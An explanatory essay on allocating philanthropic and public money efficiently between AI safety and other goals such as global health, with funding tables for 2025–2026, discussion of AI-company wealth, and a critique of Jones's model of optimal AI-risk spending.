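# Efficient Allocation of Public and Philanthropic Money across AI Safety and Other Goals

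## What it means to allocate money efficiently across goals

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including technical research, evaluation, security and governance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some risks from the most capable systems are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary *International AI safety report 2026*, groups these risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions, and systemic risks (such as those to the labour market).

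Governments and charitable foundations pay for AI safety work, and they also pay for vaccines, pandemic preparedness and basic science. Their money is limited, so each extra dollar for one goal normally means a dollar less for another. But sometimes a funder could divide the same money differently and do more for one goal without doing less for any other. People who disagree about how much AI safety matters could all accept such a change, so it makes sense to look for one before arguing about priorities.

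A *goal* is an outcome that a funder wants more of and can at least roughly measure, such as years of healthy life or a lower chance of an AI catastrophe. An *allocation* is a division of money among programmes, budgets and years. The *marginal return* on a programme is what the next dollar spent on it adds to a goal. This can be much less than the average dollar has added, because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. The *opportunity cost* of a dollar is the best thing it would have bought elsewhere.

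One allocation *dominates* another if it fits the funder's budget, matches the other on every goal and beats it on at least one. The *efficiency frontier* is the set of results from which no goal can be advanced further without setting another back. *Efficient Allocation of Resources* (Koopmans, 1951) gives nearly the same definition for production: a set of outputs is efficient if no other attainable set has at least as much of every output and more of one. Koopmans wanted a definition that would work where no market sets prices, and one of his examples was the routing of empty railroad cars. The definition is useful for grant-making because no market sets prices there either.

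### Moving to the frontier and moving along it

Suppose a funder can choose among three allocations that cost the same. Allocation A yields 10 units of safety and 10 of health, B yields 12 and 10, and C yields 14 and 8. The units are arbitrary. A unit of health might be a thousand years of healthy life, and a unit of safety might be a small reduction in the probability of disaster. Suppose also that B and C lie on the frontier.

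Going from A to B adds 2 units of safety without reducing health. This is an improvement without loss, which economists call a *Pareto improvement*. Going from B to C, along the frontier, also adds 2 units of safety but reduces health by 2. The *exchange rate between goals* is how much of one goal a funder gives up to gain a unit of another when money moves at the margin. Between B and C, it averages 1 unit of health per unit of safety.

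Arguments tend to go wrong when they move straight from A to C. C is efficient and A isn't, but C does not dominate A, because health falls from 10 to 8. A reformer who shows that A is wasteful and then proposes C is combining an improvement with a tradeoff between safety and health. The evidence of waste justifies moving only as far as B. Moving from B to C needs a separate argument about what safety and health are worth.

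### The equal-exchange-rate condition

Money is split across many budgets, and no one can see the whole frontier from a single budget. But there is a test for efficiency that uses only the effect of adding or removing a little money from each one.

Two budgets that fund safety and health through different programmes can sometimes achieve more of both without any extra money or transfers between them. Suppose the last $1 million in the first budget buys either 2 units of safety or 2 of health, while in the second it buys either 1 unit of safety or 3 of health. Moving $1 million from health to safety in the first budget adds 2 units of safety and removes 2 of health. Moving $1 million from safety to health in the second adds 3 units of health and removes 1 of safety. Together, the two shifts leave each goal one unit ahead.

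In general, suppose the last dollar in budget *j* can buy either *s*ⱼ units of safety or *h*ⱼ units of health. The budget's exchange rate is *r*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ, the health given up per unit of safety. If *r*₁ is lower than *r*₂, the first budget can produce one more unit of safety by giving up *r*₁ units of health, while the second produces one less unit of safety and gains *r*₂ units of health. Total safety stays the same and total health rises by *r*₂ − *r*₁. As money moves, diminishing returns bring the two rates closer together, and the gain disappears when they are equal. So when returns diminish smoothly, an allocation is efficient only if **every budget that funds both goals has the same exchange rate between them**.

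(A budget that funds only one goal can be fine as it is. A health ministry that spends nothing on AI safety may be one where the first unit of safety would cost more health than it costs anywhere else.)

Koopmans proved a version of this for an economy with many managers. Each manager must be efficient within the activities he controls, and one set of "efficiency prices" must fit all the managers at once. These prices do not depend on a market, because they follow from the technology and the requirement of efficiency. An efficient state will persist if managers follow the pricing rules, but Koopmans did not claim that the rules would make an inefficient economy efficient in any stated time.

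Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, reached the same condition for separate items. Their numerical example divides five goods between two parties, who can stand in here for two goals. Good 4 is worth 40 to party A and 10 to party B, while good 5 is worth 30 to A and 40 to B. If B has good 4 and A has good 5, swapping them raises A's total by 10 and B's by 30. To rule out every such swap, the allocator applies one critical ratio to all the goods. A good goes to A if the ratio of A's value to B's is above the critical ratio, and to B if it is below. If B must receive half of the total value it places on the five goods, the critical ratio is 2, and a lottery decides who gets the one good whose ratio is exactly 2. Other critical ratios give other efficient divisions, and trying all of them is one way to trace the frontier. Weinstein and Zeckhauser compare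 the ratios to exchange rates between countries.

Grants complicate this because they often can't be divided. Koopmans's model leaves out indivisible projects and increasing returns, and even within it, some efficient points are at corners of the frontier, where the rate for gaining a unit differs from the rate for giving one up. In practice, a budget therefore implies a range of rates. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere 2023) shows how to infer this range from a funder's choices. In its example, the grants that an imaginary foundation accepts and rejects imply that a unit of the "green" cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the "red" one. A second budget that implied a range of 0.5 to 0.9 would be compatible with the first because the ranges overlap. If it implied 0.8 to 1.2 instead, that would point to a missed improvement, provided that the funder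 could scale the grants to match.

Increasing returns are a bigger problem for the test, because two budgets can have identical exchange rates and still be inefficient. Each may half-fund a safety institute and a clinic, when together they would have done more for both goals by funding one whole institute and one whole clinic.

### One pot, one programme per goal

In a simpler case, a foundation has $100 million to split between one safety programme and one health programme, and it gives $10 million to safety and $90 million to health. It cannot do better on both by moving money. The total is fixed, so an extra dollar for safety has to come out of health, and if that dollar was buying any health, health falls. The same holds at 50–50, at 1–99 and at every other split, so every split lies on the frontier. With only one programme for each goal, there is only one exchange rate between safety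 and health, and no other rate for it to differ from.

A lopsided split is therefore not evidence of waste. If a foundation spends 1% of its money on AI safety, that reflects its priorities or its history, but showing that the split is inefficient requires more facts.

The result holds only if all of the money is well spent. If $5 million goes unspent, or the health programme has run out of useful things to buy, or a manager pays twice the going price for laboratory time, one goal can gain without the other losing.

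### Where an improvement can hide

The single pot has one owner and one budget. Each goal has one programme, which affects only that goal. Removing any of these features makes an improvement possible.

When a goal has several programmes, a funder may back a weaker one even though a stronger one is available. Suppose $1 million buys 2 units of safety in one programme and 3 in another. A funder paying for the weaker programme could switch and gain a unit of safety with no effect on health. It could also put two-thirds of the money into the stronger programme, keep safety at 2, and spend the rest on health. Idle cash and bad management are inefficiencies of the same kind. This kind is probably the easiest to demonstrate, because nobody has to compare the value of safety with that of health.

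With several budgets or several years, exchange rates can differ. Sempere objects to a foundation giving each cause a fixed sum every year. Suppose that one year strong projects in the green cause go unfunded while weak ones in the red cause get money, and the next year the reverse happens. The foundation would get more of both if it moved money to green in the first year and to red in the second. Sempere concedes that finding these swaps is hard. He thinks estimates of value are fairly advanced for global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Better estimates could cost more than the swaps gain, but he doubts they would for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars, since he puts their cost below $10 million.

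Some projects affect more than one goal, and a manager responsible for a single goal has little reason to count the effects on the others. Suppose a safety office chooses a $1 million project that produces 5 units of safety over one that produces 4 units of safety and 3 of health. That choice is right if only safety counts. But if the office took the other project, and $500,000 then moved from health to safety, reducing health by 1 unit and increasing safety by 2, the result would be one more unit of safety and two more of health than under the office's original choice. Projects can also harm other goals, and the office may fund one of these without noticing the harm.

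The last possibility is that separate funders have not made an agreement that would serve both their goals. No one can order two independent foundations to align their exchange rates, but they can agree that each will fund the projects it is better placed to run, including some that serve the other's goal. Two funders who pay for opposite sides of the same campaign could both stop and give the money to something they both value. These agreements require consent and trust as well as sound calculations, so funders may be unable to achieve an improvement that is possible on paper.

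### Goals, people and compensation

This section has so far required that no goal lose, but welfare economics usually applies that requirement to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* states the Pareto principle as the view that a change is an improvement if it makes every member of the population better off, with variants that allow some members to be unaffected.

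These tests can give different results for the same reallocation. Suppose a health agency closes a clinic in one district and uses the money for mosquito nets in another. Total years of healthy life go up and AI safety is unaffected, so no goal is set back, but the clinic's patients are worse off. Koopmans separated efficient production from the desirable distribution of income and goods at the outset, and his paper deals only with production.

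Nearly every public policy hurts somebody, so the person-by-person test usually can't rank one policy above another. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser test. Under Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers afterwards. Under Hicks's version, it counts if the losers could not have compensated the winners for going without it. Neither version requires anyone to pay. A reallocation worth $5 million to one group that costs another group $3 million passes Kaldor's test, even if the second group is left $3 million worse off.

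The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard objections to compensation tests such as Kaldor-Hicks. A test of this kind can rank A above B and also B above A. If the winners do compensate the losers, the test is unnecessary, because the ordinary Pareto principle already approves the result. If they don't, the fact that they could have is little comfort to the losers. The test also favours the rich, who can pay more for what they want. Cost-benefit analysts still rely on very similar criteria. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, argues that the Kaldor-Hicks standard is ethically acceptable only in a society that already has basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability.

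An analyst can do the same with goals by putting a dollar value on safety and on health, adding them up, and approving the move from B to C because the total has risen. The higher total may be an excellent reason to choose C, but it depends on the dollar values, and the move still reduces health by 2 units.

### Efficient allocations can still be bad ones

In the single-pot case, spending everything on safety is efficient, and so is spending everything on health. An efficient allocation can still leave the poorest patients with nothing, because totals don't show who receives what. It can also be unwise, because the estimates behind it may be wrong or the list of goals may be too short. For example, if allocation A also trained a generation of scientists and B did not, B would no longer dominate A once training counted as a goal.

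Choosing a point on the frontier means deciding how much each goal is worth. Coefficient Giving discusses how to rank causes on its page about *worldview diversification*, the practice of splitting a foundation's money among budgets guided by different moral and empirical views. It holds that the rankings depend almost entirely on moral assumptions and that more data will not settle them. "Almost entirely" seems a little strong, since the estimates themselves are very much in dispute, but even perfect estimates would not settle the choice between B and C.

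The claim that AI safety is underfunded is mostly a claim about that choice. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US policymakers place on a life and concludes that very large spending could be justified. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls underinvestment in safety "colossal" because a hypothetical benevolent planner would give up a large part of the world's consumption to avoid extinction. In both cases, the money for safety would come from something else, either household consumption or the race to build more capable AI. The arguments may well be right, and if they are, society should accept the trade.

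Anyone who calls an allocation inefficient has to identify a particular change, within the money available, that advances one goal and leaves every other goal at least where it was. They don't need a view on whether safety gets too little. Someone who thinks safety already gets too much money under allocation A has the same reason to prefer B as someone who thinks it gets far too little.

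## How much is spent on AI safety, by whom, and how much of it could be moved

Philanthropic funders gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the rows in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, says its figures are often best guesses from public information. Most of the 2025 figures describe past giving, while most of the 2026 figures are plans or estimates.

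| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation and adviser, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409m (grants) | $1bn (target, all catastrophic risks) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m (estimate) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m (reported) | $200m (target) |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m (reported) | $100m (target, upper limit) |
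| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m (target) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, mostly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35m (grants) | $64m (grants recommended) |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled grant round | $0 | $45m (estimate) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m (estimate) | $40m (estimate) |
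| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m (grants) | $20m (estimate) |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | about $0 | $11m (projected from grants so far) |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers's fund | no figure | $10m (estimate) |
| Manifund | Open grant platform | $6m (grants) | $8m (projected from grants so far) |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m (grants) | $4m (estimate) |
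| **Total** | | **about $570m** | **about $1.85bn** |

Coefficient Giving supplies 72% of the first total and 54% of the second, so an error in its row matters more than errors in all the small rows combined. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Outsiders can trace grants for only about a third of the 2026 total. Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million for 2026 when Manifund checked them, but they left out three large grants that Coefficient had announced: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute being set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Including these brings the traceable amount to about $527 million. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations and payouts from BlueDot and Manifund brings it to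 about $606 million. The rest may well arrive, since Coefficient updates its lists late and several other funders publish few details. But Longview has taken down the page that stated its $200 million target, and in a later job advertisement it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

### Governments and companies

The table covers only philanthropy, so it excludes public research grants and the budgets of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office.

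Public programmes are hard to add to the total because some of them mix public and private money. For example, the UK institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, including two funders already in the table, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Nobody has published how much each backer contributed, so adding the whole fund would count some charitable money twice.

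In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge with CAISI. The programme pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI systems. Its current awards are worth about $1.5 million each over one year, but we can't estimate its total spending without knowing how many awards there are.

AI companies may spend more on safety than all the foundations do, but outsiders can't easily tell. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic does much of its safety research in-house. Anthropic's share prospectus puts its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That category includes both safety experiments and the training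 of more powerful models. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

Even a full set of accounts would not settle what counts as safety spending, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That is weak evidence about its actual spending, since a company selling shares has a reason to sound like a normal business.

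Companies' outside giving is easier to see. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing time that it values at $250 million to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread over five years, that is $50 million a year. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has committed $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down.

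### How the count goes wrong

Regranted money is easy to count twice. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, which is nearly all of the $4 million in the table's last row. About $2.8 million of that $3.7 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, so most of it also appears in Lightcone's $45 million. The other $0.9 million is seed money for the successor fund and will pay for safety work only when that fund makes grants.

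BlueDot also regrants money, and in 2025 Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has passed $2.8 million through Manifund this year. Even if every dollar BlueDot gives away came from another row, these overlaps would total less than $20 million, or about 1% of the 2026 total. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. If Coefficient's billion includes that too, the overlap is still under 3%. Manifund warns that its rows overlap but doubts that this changes the overall picture, and these figures seem to support that view.

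Loose categories do more damage. Coefficient's $1 billion is for "catastrophic risks", a term that also covers pandemics. Its 2025 giving shows how much the label can matter:

- $324 million went through its fund for AI.
- $351 million is what Coefficient says it committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.
- $409 million is the total once its general fund for catastrophic risks joins the AI fund.

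The smallest and largest figures differ by $85 million, which is more than any other funder in the table gave that year. Macroscopic's $100 million has the same problem, because it covers all of that funder's interests, including animal welfare.

A category can also be too narrow. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. The *International AI Safety Report* covers labour market disruption as a risk, but few of the funders in the table would call such work AI safety.

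Counting pledges as spending causes the largest errors. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, for curing diseases as well as for AI. In June 2026 it was planning to invest more than $1 billion over the next year. In September the news site Inside Philanthropy, which Manifund cites, found that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. The pledge was therefore more than 100 times the cash paid out. For its AI programme alone, the foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but it had published no list of them by 1 November. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is a guess at the final total. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised.

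Cumulative totals can also be mistaken for annual budgets. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, maps the organisations that warn about AI and the donors behind them. Fortune (2025) reports her finding that a small circle of philanthropists had put more than $1 billion, a cumulative total, into efforts to study or mitigate existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research as evidence that someone had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

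Her figure adds together several donors' gifts and covers both research and advocacy. One of the donors is Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, FTX's collapse led to clawbacks of grants from his Future Fund, so charities did not keep everything he gave. The billion may be a fair estimate of what these donors have given, but it is a poor measure of spending on public persuasion. Manifund's own database, Trace, needs similar care because the $3.5 billion of AI safety funding it tracks includes grants going back to 2007.

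Some money could be counted twice in a comparison of AI safety and global health spending. When Coefficient and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the companies when they fund AI policy. A tally of AI safety spending could reasonably include the investment, and a tally of health spending could include the donated shares. Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars on these terms by the end of 2027.

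### Compared with global health and AI development

Even without these corrections, $1.85 billion is small by the standards of global health. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described $40 billion a year as four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, which implies that the foundation spends $8–10 billion a year. Taking the 2026 plans at face value, all the philanthropy in the table comes to about a fifth of that amount, and much of the foundation's spending goes to health.

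Within Coefficient, funding for the two causes is closer in size. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that in July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health charities, to $1 billion. This matches Coefficient's 2026 figure for catastrophic risks, although a commitment isn't the same as a year's grants.

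The gap between spending on AI safety and spending on AI development is wider. Anthropic alone spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. That is about 13 times what all the funders in the table gave to AI safety that year. Some of Anthropic's computing supports safety research, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate spending that adds risk from spending that reduces it.

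As in the single-pot example, lopsided ratios like these are not in themselves evidence of waste.

### Which money can move

*Movable money* is money that its owner could lawfully and practically spend on a different goal. Much of the money for AI safety is not movable.

Public budgets are the most rigid. A legislature appropriates money for a specific purpose. An official who runs an AI evaluation office can choose which models to test but can't spend the office's budget on vaccines. The legislature can change the purpose, usually in the next budget. Gifts in kind are just as rigid, because a laboratory can't use computing time donated by Nvidia to fund a clinic.

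*Earmarked* money comes from donors who chose the cause before anyone chose a grantee. About $420 million of the 2026 total appears to be earmarked, including the money that Longview directs and the funds at Astralis, Lightcone Commons and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Managers of a pooled fund can normally move money between safety projects but not to other causes such as malaria. The donors could switch causes with their next gift.

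*Discretionary* money is money whose funder can still choose the cause. Coefficient is the clearest case, because it works on about a dozen causes. Together with Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it accounts for about $1.18 billion of the 2026 total. But more than half of Coefficient's billion has gone into grants that it has listed or announced, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has already recommended its grants. This leaves at most about $600 million, a third of the year's total, that could still have gone to another cause when Manifund took its count. The true amount is probably much lower, because Coefficient doesn't publish every grant promptly and some of its billion was never for AI.

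Reformers would therefore do better to look at next year's discretionary budgets than at this year's total. Taking back a promised grant may be lawful, but it would seriously harm an organisation that has already hired people expecting the money.

The OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million makes up the rest of the table. This money is *tied to a company's shares*, because the foundation's wealth is mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI. Olson values the stake at $130 billion, which matches an older $500 billion valuation of the whole company, so the stake is probably worth more now. The owner of such wealth may not have picked a cause yet, but can't spend the money until someone buys the shares.

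### The money expected from AI fortunes

Berger projects that AI wealth will add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He says the figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe used what KSL calls "napkin math" to estimate at least $37 billion a year. Both estimates cover giving to all causes. If 5% of Berger's figure went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the 2026 total.

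Half of Berger's condition was met when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company won't list in 2026, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it is considering 2027.

Anthropic's own giving runs through three channels, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes in detail:

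| Channel | Value | When it can move | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74bn at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet | Anthropic has put in the shares, but it wholly owns the fund |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | about $70bn at $87.64 a share | Most shares locked up until about May 2027, possibly a little less | Pledged; the match adds one or three shares for each |
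| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn at $83 a share | Lockup of up to a year, with some shares eligible at about six months | Revocable and not legally binding |

Investors paid $83 a share in the offering, and the shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Early on the first day of trading, when the shares were at around $95, the first two channels were worth about $156 billion. By 23 November they were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times the philanthropic total for AI safety in 2026.

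The estimated value of the founders' pledge has changed even more. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offering price it reached $112 billion. The pledge stayed at 80% throughout. The estimates nearly tripled because the shares became more valuable, and they could shrink just as fast.

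Very little of this wealth has become cash for charity. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, that is about $1.9 billion, or a little over 1% of their holdings. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Even then, shares given to donor-advised funds could stay there for years, because these charitable accounts have no required annual payout.

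Anthropic has announced some smaller gifts and commitments, including the $200 million for work on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to recipients such as a food bank. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. These four amounts total $440 million, but only the gift to Public First Action, about 9% of the total, clearly pays for AI safety, and it is political spending rather than charity.

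The Public Benefit Fund may not help AI safety much either. Anthropic says its safety research will stay mostly inside the company and the fund will make other kinds of giving possible, possibly including work on AI's effects on jobs. The fund cannot use its shares for lobbying or political donations. The founders have not settled on recipients, but the US Treasury Secretary says at least one founder will soon give to a savings programme for children.

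Employees are probably the best prospect. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long supported AI safety. Transformer expects these ties to shape where the money goes. It also reports one charity director's argument that donors who expect such a windfall should value their own dollars more now than later.

Some safety organisations may be unable to take donations from Anthropic employees. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and a reviewer that relied on its employees' donations might find it hard to look independent. Transformer names Astralis among the likely beneficiaries of employees' giving, but according to Manifund, Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

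## Estimating what an extra dollar buys

A funder needs to know what the next dollar would add to each goal. For malaria, the funder can start from counts of past deaths, but AI safety has no such count because the catastrophe the money is supposed to prevent hasn't happened. Every estimate depends on assumptions, beginning with the choice of unit.

### Choosing the units

Coefficient Giving uses a single scale for its health and anti-poverty grants. It first measures health benefits in *disability-adjusted life years*, or DALYs. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. The Global Burden of Disease, an international research project, gives each condition a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). Severe malaria has a weight of 0.113, so a year of it counts as 0.113 DALYs.

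Coefficient assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone. Its unit is the value of one extra dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. An extra dollar is therefore worth 100 units to someone who earns $500 a year. Doubling anyone's income for a year is worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about 35,000 units.

Coefficient joins the two scales by valuing a DALY averted at 100,000 units, roughly three income doublings. It chose this number after looking at studies of what people will pay, or what wages they will give up, to lower their risk of death. Most of those studies value a year of healthy life at between 0.5 and 10 times a year's income, so the evidence would also support other values. The single scale let Coefficient set a minimum return for its grants, which in 2021 was 1,000 units per dollar, or one year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient has since revised that minimum.

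That scale does not cover catastrophic risks. The natural unit for AI safety is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can observe a probability falling from 1% to 0.99%. Funders therefore often count a *proxy*, something they can observe and expect to lower the probability, such as researchers trained or papers published.

The choice of proxy can decide which allocation looks dominated. Suppose two training courses cost the same and have no effect on health. Course P trains 100 people, 20 of whom still work on AI safety two years later. Course Q trains 60 people, 30 of whom do. An allocation that includes P dominates the same allocation with Q in its place if the funder counts people trained, but is dominated by it if the funder counts people still working on AI safety after two years.

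Merging two goals into one unit can have the same effect. Suppose allocation X averts 100 DALYs, while Y averts 80 and doubles 90 people's incomes for a year. If health and income are separate goals, neither allocation dominates. On Coefficient's scale, X scores 10 million and Y about 11.1 million, so Y ranks higher. But if a DALY were worth five income doublings instead of three, X would rank higher. The ranking depends on the exchange rate built into the unit, as it does with dollar values.

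(Rescaling a unit is harmless. Stating risk reductions in millionths instead of percentage points multiplies every allocation's safety score by the same number, so the ranking can't change.)

### What society would pay to avoid a catastrophe

Without direct evidence, we can ask how much avoiding the risk would be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* uses the value of about $10 million per death prevented that US agencies apply when writing safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten years, that is roughly 12% of GDP a year. The paper also compares the risk with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity.

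His main calculation puts no value on future generations. He notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to prevent catastrophes even if only people alive today count.

These figures are the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend depends on what spending achieves, and for that Jones assumes a curve:

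risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, which he sets at half. Spending is *x*, and α determines how quickly it reduces the risk. To choose α, Jones assumes that spending an entire year of the country's GDP on the problem would remove a share ξ of the removable risk, which he also sets at half. Each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left. In the model, the danger arrives once, after ten years.

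Spending is at its best level when the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of risk reduction. With these inputs, Jones calculates that level as 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The results below come from changing one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
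| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then draws the inputs at random 10 million times. The average answer is 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the runs justify spending at least 1%. But a third of all runs justify spending nothing, mostly those in which the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

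The paper approximates the return on the first dollar as ξ times the number of years times the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, that is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or $3 of benefit per dollar. If either ξ or φ is one-fifth as large, the return falls to 60 cents and the best amount to spend is zero. The answer depends as heavily on the effect of spending as on the value of a life, which researchers have studied for decades. No such research exists on the effect of spending, because no country has ever devoted a year's GDP to AI safety.

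The March 2025 version of the paper also seems to contain an error in how it counts time. By Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth 40%. The likely cause is that the model measures spending in ten-year blocks but values a life in single years of consumption. Measuring both in single years cuts the return on the first dollar from $3 to 30 cents, or 42 cents without the rounding in Jones's shortcut, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case becomes zero.

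Large spending could still be right, but only under stronger assumptions. With the time units corrected and Jones's other inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation in the way Jones does would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year even if the risk were 1%. His conclusion therefore still holds for people who accept the survey estimates or care about their descendants, but not for those who accept only his cautious baseline.

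*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also examines how much extinction risk its benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on whether there is a limit to how good life can get as people grow richer. If there is, even very fast AI-driven growth can't make up for a chance of extinction, and the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all if the risk can't be eliminated. If there is no limit, the expected gains from abundance can outweigh the expected loss. In both cases, the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk.

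### From the total to the next dollar

Both papers are about how much to spend in total, but the next dollar can bring a poor return even when a large total is justified. People might be willing to pay trillions to eliminate a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce, and a grant made tomorrow could then achieve nothing.

Jones's curve implies a return on the next dollar, but that isn't evidence of what grants achieve. Philanthropists may give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, which is less than 0.01% of US GDP (roughly $29 trillion). At such low spending, the curve is almost a straight line. Raising spending to 1% of GDP, about $290 billion a year, would reduce the effect of each extra dollar on risk by only 7%. The curve doesn't account for a shortage of researchers or a slow year of hiring. Jones fitted it to a guess about spending on the scale of the whole economy, so the return on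 the first billion follows from the shape he chose.

### Comparing particular funds

In May 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds. It said at the launch that its model covered eight of these funds: GiveWell's All Grants Fund, a fund for reducing lead exposure, three animal welfare funds, and one each for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy.

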